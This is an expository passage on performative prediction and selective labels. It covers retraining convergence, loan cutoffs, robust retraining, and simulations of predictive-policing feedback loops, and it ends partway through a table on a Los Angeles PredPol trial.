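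For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is the size of ε. With ε = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the website's initial gap from 20 to about 0.02, roughly a thousandfold. With ε = 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a counterexample for each condition. For sensitivity, they use the festival rule with 1 in place of 10. For strong convexity, they use a loss equal to a constant times the outcome times θ, with θ confined between −1 and 1. This loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end. A tiny change in the data can reverse the slope, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. For smoothness, they use a loss with a kink that small changes in the data can move a long way.

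These are worst cases, and a particular system may converge well outside the guaranteed range. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with loan applicants who altered features, such as their number of open credit lines, in response to the model. In a version with two features, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε well below 1, but retraining settled near the optimum at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

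### Decisions with a cutoff

The data can also change abruptly in response to a small change in the model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 if it is below. No single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such abrupt changes are common in practice, because doctors and schools often act only when a predicted risk crosses a cutoff. The theorem would not apply in those cases.

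Each person's data jump when their score crosses the cutoff, but the theorem concerns the whole population. Suppose 10,000 patients have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a new model raises every score by 0.01. Only about 100 patients cross the cutoff, so the overall data change gradually and ε can be finite. The objection is strongest when many people share the same score or when one public forecast covers everyone.

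### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with biased coins. In one version, one kind of coin would land heads 60% of the time if nobody made a forecast, and the other kind 40%. A forecast moves the true probability further from 50%, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%.

For the first kind of coin, the stable forecast is 62.5%. It is exactly right because it raises the true probability from 60% to 62.5%. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, but it raises the true probability to only 63.3%, so it is more than three points too high. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

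A model can reduce its error by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the data towards something easier to predict, which they call steering. A platform that minimised performative risk would therefore have a reason to make its users more predictable, whether or not they benefited. "Optimal" here means only that the chosen loss is as low as possible. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in this setting and point out that a loss can reward favourable outcomes instead.

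Stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When people respond strongly, a stable model can be as bad as possible.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs such a case. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average, since the event happens half the time. The mean squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01.

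Events forecast at 50% happen almost exactly half the time, so these forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. Perdomo proved that a developer who may randomise can always produce calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them. This answers Morgenstern, but calibration is a weak standard when the forecaster also influences the event.

### Populations that remember earlier models

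People may respond to last year's model as well as this year's. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) models this by letting the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data, with ε limiting the response to each. Retraining then converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. For squared error, ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1.

One of their examples, adapted to the festivals, shows why. Suppose attendance is 10, plus 0.6 times last year's attendance, plus 0.6 times the forecast. The forecast θ equals last year's attendance, so this year's attendance is 10 + 1.2θ, and the forecasts grow without limit, as before. Without the term for last year's attendance, they would have settled at 25.

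The website's developer could easily miss this danger. If the website raised its forecast by one thousand and kept it there, attendance would rise by 600 in the first year and by 1,500 eventually, because each year's larger crowd would attract more people the next year. A developer who measured the response after one year would find ε = 0.6 and wrongly expect retraining to settle.

Delay alone is less serious. Brown and colleagues found that when some groups react to the current model and others to older ones, retraining still converges if εβ/γ is below 1, but more slowly. In their loan simulation with three such groups and ε = 25, the group that reacted fastest received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, before the gap closed.

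They warn that an institution has no clear way to check that people follow a fixed response rule, let alone measure its sensitivity.

### Results that need weaker assumptions

Retraining fails in the festival example when ε = 1.2, but a line of algebra still gives the stable forecast. With many parameters, there may be no such shortcut. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding even a roughly stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known fast method. This is true even with squared error and straight-line responses.

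A developer can force the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty for large parameters, which increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues caution that this may remove the meaningful solutions. In the festival example with ε = 1.2, adding a penalty of 0.5θ² to the squared error makes the forecasts converge to 33.3 thousand people, a third below the 50 thousand who come.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that retraining also settles if the model doesn't affect a share α of the data and (1 − α)εβ/γ, rather than εβ/γ, is below 1. Suppose ε is 1.2, but a quarter of festivals never publish the forecast and each of these draws 10 thousand people. The ratio is now 0.9, and the website's single forecast settles at 100 thousand. That is the correct average, but festivals that publish the forecast draw 130 thousand and the others draw 10 thousand, so the forecast is badly wrong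 for both groups.

Farina and Perdomo remove the conditions on the distribution map by letting the developer choose at random among successive models. The training method must have "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded. In the example where forecasts alternated between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data brings the forecasts close to one half, the optimum.

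This supports keeping older data, as in the example of the 100 disputes, but doing so doesn't remove a runaway effect. With ε = 1.2, a website that averaged all past attendances would forecast 24 thousand after four rounds instead of 54 thousand, and its forecasts would keep growing. If it never published a forecast above 100 thousand, it would eventually stay at that limit while 130 thousand people came. The forecast of 100 thousand counts as stable because no permitted forecast fits that attendance better.

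Random mixtures used to require too many deployments for a platform that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the deployments needed to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the parameters have fixed limits, averaging the models in their mixture gives a single stable model, even when the ratio is exactly 1 and ordinary retraining can fail. Both results require a convex loss, which most neural networks don't have.

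### What convergence says about bias

When the original theorem applies, retraining reaches the same stable model from any starting point, so it removes any bias that was only in the first model, but not the effect of people's response to the predictions. With ε = 0.5, the website ends with a forecast of 20, which is the right number for planning car parks. But it is twice the attendance there would have been with a forecast of 0, so someone who used the website's later records to judge how popular festivals are would be misled.

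If more than one stable model exists, a bias in the first model can become permanent. Suppose borrowers in groups A and B would each default 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate and 20% of the time at a higher one. The bank charges the higher rate to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. Its first model predicts a risk of 12% for group A and 18% for group B, so only group B pays the higher rate. After one round of retraining, the predictions are 10% and 20%, and further retraining doesn't change them.

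Both forecasts now match the records exactly, so in that sense retraining has corrected the error in both groups. But the second group defaults twice as often as the first only because the first model put it above the cutoff. A forecast of 10% would also have come true for that group, with a lower average squared error (0.09 instead of 0.16).

The usual check for convergence would not reveal this. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), developers in practice stop retraining once the updates to the model become small enough, and here the updates fall to zero after one round. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. The bank could discover its mistake by charging some of the second group the ordinary rate and seeing how many default.

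## Theory of retraining when only accepted cases show their outcome

Suppose a bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. Each year 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 80% of each group would repay. The bank's first model predicts 90% for group A and 60% for group B. The bank lends to everyone in group A, about 800 of them repay, and retraining corrects the group's estimate to 80%. It lends to nobody in group B, so it has no repayments or defaults to learn from, and the estimate for group B stays at 60% however often the bank retrains.

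A 70% cutoff makes sense if the bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. The average loan to group B would then earn $100, so the error costs the bank $100,000 a year in missed profit. The missed profit doesn't appear in the bank's records, which show only that the model predicted 80% repayment and 80% of borrowers repaid.

If group B repaid 60% of the time but the model predicted 90%, the bank would lend, lose money and lower its estimate within a year. A lender finds out when it has wrongly accepted applicants, but not when it has wrongly rejected them. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, call false acceptances self-correcting and false rejections self-fulfilling. The second term is a little loose, because rejecting group B doesn't make its members less likely to repay. It only prevents the lender from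 seeing repayments that would contradict the forecast.

Computer scientists call such data selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues about judges who grant bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out the same gap in fraud detection, where a bank that refuses to open an account it suspects of fraud never learns whether it was right. If the bank then counts every refused account as fraudulent, its measured rate of false alarms is zero by definition.

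### Bad luck lasts longer than good luck

The first model can be wrong by chance alone, without prejudice or bad records. Suppose a bank starts by lending to 20 randomly chosen members of a group that repays 80% of the time, and stops lending to the group if its estimated repayment rate is 70% or lower. There is about a one in five chance that 14 or fewer of the 20 repay, which ends the lending, so no later loans can correct the estimate. Starting with 100 loans reduces that chance to about 1%. A group that repays only 60% of the time may also get too high an estimate at first, but the bank then makes more loans to it, and their outcomes soon bring the estimate down. Across many groups, the bank's estimates therefore end up too low on average.

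Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved a version of this for a learner that refits its model after every round to all the outcomes it has seen. In their example, one applicant in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the rest, so other applicants' repayments give no information about it. The group's true value is just above the cutoff, by at most 1/√n in units of the noise, where n is the number of group members in the random starting sample. The first estimate then has a fixed chance of falling below the cutoff, in which case the learner never sees another outcome from the group. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero.

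This depends on the group having nothing in common with the others. A model with a single repayment rate for both A and B would have corrected its forecast for group B using group A's loans, but that forecast would have been wrong if the two groups differed. Most models are between these two extremes, so what happens to refused applicants depends on how the model extrapolates from accepted ones.

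### Why reweighting fails under a fixed cutoff

A standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to weight each accepted case by one divided by its chance of acceptance. For example, if a bank approved one in four applicants of some kind at random, it can count each of their loans four times to restore the right proportions.

Under a fixed cutoff, an applicant's chance of approval is either one or zero. Every approved applicant gets a weight of one, so reweighting leaves the data unchanged. The refused applicants would need a weight of one divided by zero, and the bank has no outcomes for them.

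The remedy requires positivity, which means that each kind of case has a chance above zero of appearing in the sample. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption when people's own predictions determine which outcomes they see. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The problem remains even if the data contain every fact the judge considered.

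De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest filling in the missing outcomes with expert opinion. If experts almost always refuse some kind of case, the developer records the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome. They tested this on the first referrals of 47,305 children to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Officials could see whether a child was later removed from home only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. The extra labels made little difference to overall performance on the real data, because call workers had confidently dismissed few calls. The researchers then made a partly artificial version of the data in which these dismissals were more common and always correct. The model trained only on investigated calls did very poorly at low false alarm rates on this version, and they could detect this only by including the dismissed calls in the test.

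The method is only as accurate as the experts' judgments. In the loan example, it would add 1,000 imaginary defaults to group B's record and reduce the estimate from 60% to zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share misconceptions, and leave that case for later work.

### Cutoffs and randomised decisions

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies whether a lender with a cutoff can recover from a bad start. It simulates a new bank that uses FICO scores, a common American credit score, and needs 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lends to everyone above some starting score. It then fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve giving the chance of repayment at each score, and from then on lends to applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%.

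With a starting score of 650 or more, the curve led to essentially useless decisions, no matter how many loans the bank had made. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions. A likely reason is that almost everyone with a high score repays, so their records contain little information about where the repayment rate drops to 70%.

They also proved that retraining can't reach the best cutoff if the first cutoff is too strict and no update ever accepts a kind of applicant that the previous model refused. Some training methods meet the second condition because they change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If all the approved borrowers repay as predicted, the model has made no mistakes on that data, so the cutoff stays the same.

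The second condition limits the result because a model that extrapolates well can lower its own cutoff. But extrapolation doesn't always work. In one of their artificial populations, logistic models with a cutoff got stuck even though repayment rose steadily with the score.

Kilbertus and his co-authors recommend an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The chance can be small, and it needn't be random. Approving every nth applicant would also work. They proved that data from any such policy are enough, in principle, to find the best decision rule, because reweighting works again.

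Suppose the bank approves 5% of group B. It makes 50 loans a year, about 40 borrowers repay, and each loan counts 20 times when the bank fits a model to all applicants. After the first year, the estimated repayment rate is 80%, give or take about six percentage points. If group B repaid only 60% of the time, those 50 loans would lose about $5,000, a small price for the chance to discover a mistake that costs $100,000 a year. A smaller chance of approval makes the weights larger and the estimate less reliable.

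Kilbertus and colleagues tested exploring policies on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome was rearrest, which a court can observe only for defendants it releases. Cutoff rules did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies were ahead even in total benefit, which includes losses from the early experiments. The test treated the records as ground truth, although they probably suffer from selective labels too. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and they leave open how much randomness would be acceptable in a court.

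A lender can also explore by assuming at first that unfamiliar applicants will repay. In the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, the lender adds an invented record of a new applicant repaying, retrains the model, and approves the applicant if the retrained model scores them above the cutoff. If the lender has no records for group B, one invented repayment is enough to raise the estimate above the cutoff. Once the lender has made enough loans to the group, the real outcomes outweigh the invented one. In their tests, among applicants the model would otherwise have refused, the method was three to five times as likely to approve one who would repay as one who wouldn't.

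Jiang and colleagues add to each forecast a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. They compare this with a lender that approves everyone for a trial period and then keeps its model fixed. To guarantee a tenfold cut in average loss, the lender with the fixed model may need 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with roughly 100 times as many for the lender using the margin.

Exploration doesn't always help, though. Jiang and colleagues cite D. Sculley's study of email spam filters, in which simply retraining on the messages the filter let through worked better than an older method that randomly accepted some messages the filter had rejected.

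### When the population also responds

The convergence theorem for performative prediction assumes that the developer sees every outcome. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied how much of the theorem still holds when a cutoff hides some outcomes. In their setting, a bank sees every applicant's features but learns about repayment only for those it approves.

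The paper's first result is an example in which the population doesn't change. The feature x is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%, and all of them would repay a loan. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and its predicted chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The bank approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

Raising θ raises the forecast for the first kind of applicant and lowers it for the second. Since nine applicants in ten are of the second kind, the best fit to the whole population is θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone and so approves everyone. But if the bank starts with any θ above zero, it approves only applicants with x = 1. All of them repay, so the best fit to the bank's records is B, the largest θ allowed. One round of retraining therefore moves the model as far as possible from θ = 0.

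With B = 5, the retrained model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the few applicants it approves and 0.7% for the rest. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome) is 0.007 on the bank's records and 4.5 on the whole population. With θ = 0, the loss on the whole population would be 0.69.

The example is deliberately extreme. A single parameter sets both forecasts, so the model can't predict repayment for one kind of applicant without predicting default for the other. A model with a separate forecast for each kind would behave like the one for groups A and B, and its second forecast would stay where it started. Still, the example shows that retraining can meet the usual convergence condition, εβ/γ < 1, and converge to the wrong model. The condition is met here because the population doesn't respond to the model at all, which makes the sensitivity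 ε zero.

### Planning for the worst about refused applicants

Valdrighi and his co-authors' remedy is to train on refused applicants as well, using a range of possible repayment rates in place of the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank knows that an applicant's chance of repaying is between l and u. The expected loss of a forecast is a straight-line function of that chance, so it is highest at one end of the range. The worst-case loss for a refused applicant is

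ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would default and Δ is the extra loss if the applicant would repay instead. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the larger of lΔ and uΔ. Approved applicants keep the ordinary loss with their real outcomes.

The effect on group B depends on how much the bank knows. If the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the formula gives a forecast of 50%, and the bank still refuses to lend. If the bank knows that the rate is between 60% and 90%, the forecast is about 73%, which is above the cutoff, so the bank lends to group B and discovers the true rate of 80%. With a range of 50% to 90%, the forecast is about 67%, which is below the cutoff, so the error remains.

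The ranges come from assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Let L be the most that the chance can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. Suppose L is half a percentage point per point of credit score, and borrowers with a score of 650 repay 75% of the time. Then an applicant with a score of 640 has a chance between 70% and 80%, and one with a score of 600 has a chance between 50% and 100%. The range widens with distance, so the bank knows least about the applicants who differ most from those it has approved.

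Valdrighi and colleagues proved that one round of this robust retraining produces a model close to the one that retraining on all the outcomes would have produced. For a logistic model, the gap is at most R/γ times the average width of the range, with the width set to zero for approved applicants. Here R is the largest norm of any applicant's feature vector and γ is the curvature of the loss.

If the gap is never more than κ, then in the long run the model stays within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the performatively stable model, which retraining with all the outcomes would reach. With κ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 if εβ/γ is 0.5 and 1.0 if it is 0.9. Missing outcomes can therefore do more harm when the population responds strongly to the model. The theorem shows that robust retraining stays near the stable model, but not that it converges.

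### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and his co-authors tested the method on a simulated population based on FICO data. In each of 400 rounds, a bank received 100,000 applicants, approved those with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying, and retrained a logistic regression. A person's credit score rose if their true chance of repaying was above 50% and fell if it was below. The change was larger when the model predicted a higher chance of repaying. The training loss included a penalty for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

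They compared six ways of retraining. The reference point was the final model of a bank that could see every outcome.

| Method | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | All applicants, with every outcome | Supplied the stable model |
| Robust retraining | Approved applicants' outcomes, and ranges for the refused | Closest to the stable model, at a distance of 0.212 |
| Accept-only | Approved applicants from the latest round | Much further away |
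| Affine risk minimization | Approved applicants from the last three rounds | Almost identical to accept-only |
| Expectation-maximization | The model's own guesses for refused applicants | Further away than robust retraining |
| Doubly robust estimator | Guesses for everyone, corrected with weighted outcomes | Diverged |

The distance of 0.212 is between two lists of model parameters, so it has no natural unit and is mainly useful for comparing methods. A model can be some distance from the stable one and still forecast well. When the population responded more strongly, expectation-maximization had about the same loss as the oracle, even though it was further from the stable model than robust retraining was.

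The doubly robust estimator probably diverged for the same reason that reweighting fails. It corrects the guesses by dividing each approved applicant's error by their chance of approval. The formula requires this chance to be above zero for every applicant, but under a cutoff it is one for everyone approved and zero for everyone refused. The test used the predicted chance of repayment instead, so an approved applicant with a 50% chance of repaying had their correction doubled, even though the bank was certain to approve them.

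Pooling data from earlier deployments didn't help, because the earlier models had also refused people with low predicted chances. In the example of the 100 disputes, keeping old judgments worked because they included the clear disputes missing from the latest year. Old records fill a gap only if they predate it. The bank's earlier data did help robust retraining, because each kind of applicant it had ever approved narrowed the ranges for similar people. The average width of the ranges fell to about 0.08.

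The bound was much less informative than the simulation. A small penalty on the parameters kept the loss strongly convex, but it guaranteed a γ of only about 0.02, so R/γ was at least 50. If the bank refused a fifth of applicants, the bound on a single round would be 0.8 or more, several times the distance in the simulation after 400 rounds.

### A constant that accepted cases cannot reveal

In the main simulation, robust retraining used the correct value of L, 0.15, which a real bank wouldn't know. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn L from accepted cases alone when the cutoff is fixed. The bank's records would be the same whether repayment declined gently below the cutoff or collapsed just beneath it.

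Moderate mistakes about L did little damage in the simulation. Setting it 50% too high raised the distance from 0.212 to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, because the ranges became narrower. That reduction isn't a reason for a bank to guess low, because ranges that are too narrow may not contain the truth, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

They suggest that experts could supply a cautious upper limit, or that the bank could approve some applicants at random. The method is meant to learn without exploration, but setting it up therefore takes either outside knowledge or a little exploration. With 2,000 random approvals, their estimate of L was 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The distance rose to 0.363, still smaller than with the competing methods, and the loss rose by only 0.001.

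### How a lender's filter differs from settlement

Loan data and trial data are both unrepresentative, but they are missing different cases. Loan data lacks outcomes for the applicants the lender rejected as poor risks, while trial data lacks mainly the disputes that settled because the two sides agreed on the likely outcome.

| Predicted chance of success | Bank with a 70% cutoff | Lawsuit in the Priest-Klein model |
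|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refused, no outcome | Usually settles, no judgment |
| 50% | Refused, no outcome | Most likely to reach judgment |
| 95% | Approved, outcome recorded | Usually settles, no judgment |

The bank has no outcomes for cases just below its cutoff, where better information would be most likely to change its decisions. Court judgments are most common in disputes close to the legal standard, so a developer has to extrapolate towards both extremes. When one litigant knows much more than the other, as in Bebchuk's model, the record may lack cases at only one extreme, which is closer to the bank's situation.

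The bank at least discovers when its forecasts are too optimistic, because it sees which of its borrowers default. But if both litigants trust the same legal forecast, they settle the case even when the forecast is wrong, so there is no trial to show whether it was too high or too low.

Reweighting is more likely to work for lawsuits, because settlement has no sharp cutoff. Even in a clear case, the two sides sometimes disagree. In the speeding example, about 1% of disputes in which the driver was 15 miles per hour above or below the limit still went to trial, so a developer could count each of those judgments 100 times. When both sides' errors were half as large, practically none of these disputes went to trial. Accurate forecasting software could therefore give the developer the same problem as the bank, with some cases having almost no chance of appearing.

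The weights are also harder to trust. They work only if tried cases resemble settled ones with the same recorded features, and a plaintiff who refuses a generous offer may have a witness the court file doesn't mention. A bank that follows its model strictly avoids this problem, because the features in its files determine who gets a loan. It can also approve some applicants it would normally refuse, whereas a company that sells legal forecasts can't make two parties go to trial.

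## Simulations of police patrols sent where crime was recorded

Crime forecasts often use the number of incidents recorded in each district without dividing it by the time officers spend there, even though the number depends partly on that time. If a department sends patrols where the count is high, the patrols find more incidents, the count rises, and the department sends even more patrols after the next forecast. By contrast, lending more to one group doesn't raise a bank's estimate of how often that group repays, because the bank divides repayments by loans.

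Most simulations of this loop use PredPol, a program that an American company of the same name sold to police departments, or a simplified version of it. The program divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate in square n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum covers the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime temporarily raises the forecast, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ is the number of further crimes expected to follow from each one, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula comes from earthquake research. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that it doesn't suit crime data, because the police don't observe crime equally well everywhere, whereas seismographs pick up earthquakes wherever they happen.

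### Drug crime in Oakland

*To Predict and Serve?* (Isaac and Lum, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. Each day, the algorithm used the previous six months of records to choose map squares for extra patrols. For comparison, the researchers estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's census data.

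The survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. The algorithm sent patrols to those same neighbourhoods. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reports that Black residents would have been targeted by patrols at about twice the rate of white residents.

That run contained no feedback, because Isaac and Lum assumed that the extra patrols found nothing new. The algorithm only reproduced the pattern already in the records. In a second run, they gave each targeted square a 20% chance per day of yielding more crimes. The forecast odds of crime in those squares, relative to the rest, then rose over time. This run does show compounding, but its speed depends on the assumed 20%.

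Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* she replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered a separate estimate of it. She adds that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug users were wrong. That is true of the second run, but the claim that patrols would go to the wrong places depends on the map being roughly right.

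### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to one officer who chooses between two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at its true rate in both districts, so any error comes from the loop and the starting records rather than from prejudice on patrol.

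If the two districts have equal crime rates, A's share of the balls settles at a random value that on average equals its starting share, so more data won't remove the error in the old records. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones at the start, A's final share will probably be between 50% and 70%, although the correct share is 50%.

If the districts' crime rates differ at all, the one with more crime eventually gets every visit. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a visit finds crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. District A would get about 48% of the visits if they were proportional to crime, but its share falls to zero.

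In a simpler version that can be worked out by hand, a department makes 1,000 visits a month and divides them in proportion to the incidents it found the month before.

| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |

The ratio of B's visits to A's grows by 10% every month, because the department counts the same small difference in crime again. By month 24, B gets about 900 of the 1,000 visits. If the department divided incidents by visits, it would find rates of 10% and 11% every month and keep making 476 visits to A and 524 to B.

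Shares change much more slowly in the urn than in this department, because the urn keeps every ball and each new one changes the shares less than the one before. If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour, B's share would typically take about 14,000 more incidents to reach 60%, and more than three trillion to reach 90%. The runaway result for rates of 10% and 11% is therefore correct in the limit but would hardly matter to a department that kept all its records.

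PredPol gives old crimes less weight and trains on a limited period. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They compared two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulation used only incidents that officers discovered, the first district's share approached 100% within 1,000 simulated days. When they ran PredPol's algorithm for a year instead, the shares varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct value.

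Their correction discards some of the incidents that patrols discover. If an officer goes to A 90% of the time, the department drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The remaining incidents are proportional to the true crime rates. The correction worked in the urn model, and it made PredPol's forecasts fluctuate around the correct ratio without changing the software.

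The correction is a form of the reweighting that failed for a bank with a fixed cutoff. It works here because the officer chooses a district at random, but it would fail in the same way for a department that patrols only the highest-ranked squares. The correction also can't account for crime being easier to see in one district than in another, for example because people deal drugs on the street in one and indoors in the other.

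### Crimes that residents report

Victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Residents can call whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports limit the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime.

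Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the urn's long-run share when it receives both kinds of incident. For the two Oakland districts, it gives these results if residents report crime at its true rate:

| Weight on incidents discovered by patrols | Long-run share of patrols for the busier district |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 6% | 56.9% |
| None | 56.7%, the correct share |

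In the urn model, a large error requires patrols to discover nearly all the incidents. That is plausible for drug possession, which has no victim to call the police, but not for burglary. PredPol's own algorithm may be less stable than the urn model, because Ensign and colleagues found that it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reported incidents.

Crime reports are also biased if residents of some districts call the police less often. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They generated crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then kept only a fraction of them to match the district's reporting rate in a survey. Two forecasting methods both predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported less.

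The error in that simulation arose without any feedback from patrols. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other. The forecast for the second district will be half as high, and next month's reports will have the same gap. Ensign and colleagues' correction wouldn't help, because it doesn't adjust reported incidents. The department would need an estimate of the reporting rates, such as the one from the Bogotá survey.

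### Baltimore, and patrols that prevent crime

Hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recent crimes, can create the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with two simple crime maps over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. One map used the past month of crimes and the other a longer history, starting with a full year. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none.

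PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and were the most evenly divided among neighbourhoods in six. But they became less even over time in all eight. Patrols based on the one-month map became less even in six scenarios, and those based on the longer history did so in three. Using a longer history seems to have slowed this drift, as it does in the urn.

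When PredPol used data on aggravated assaults alone, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used data on all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. This kind of feedback sends more patrols to whichever places gain a lead in recorded crime, and those places depend on the city and the type of crime.

Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. Like Ensign and colleagues, they also assumed that patrols don't affect how much crime occurs. If patrols prevent more incidents than they discover, recorded crime falls where officers go, and the feedback becomes self-defeating.

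*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) describes a mathematical model with this kind of feedback, in which patrols reduce burglary but respond to old data. By the time they have suppressed one hotspot, another has formed elsewhere, so crime rises and falls in cycles instead of concentrating in the records of one district. The average crime level was 1.03 with these delayed patrols, 1.2 when patrols never moved, and 0.92 when they responded perfectly to current data.

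### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's developers answered the concern about bias with data from a randomised experiment. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined arrests in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, assigned at random, and the officers weren't told which. Both methods targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

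The ethnic mix of arrests was about the same whether or not the algorithm chose the boxes (p = 0.70), and total arrests in each division didn't rise significantly on days when it did. Arrests inside the boxes, however, roughly doubled on those days.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
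|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
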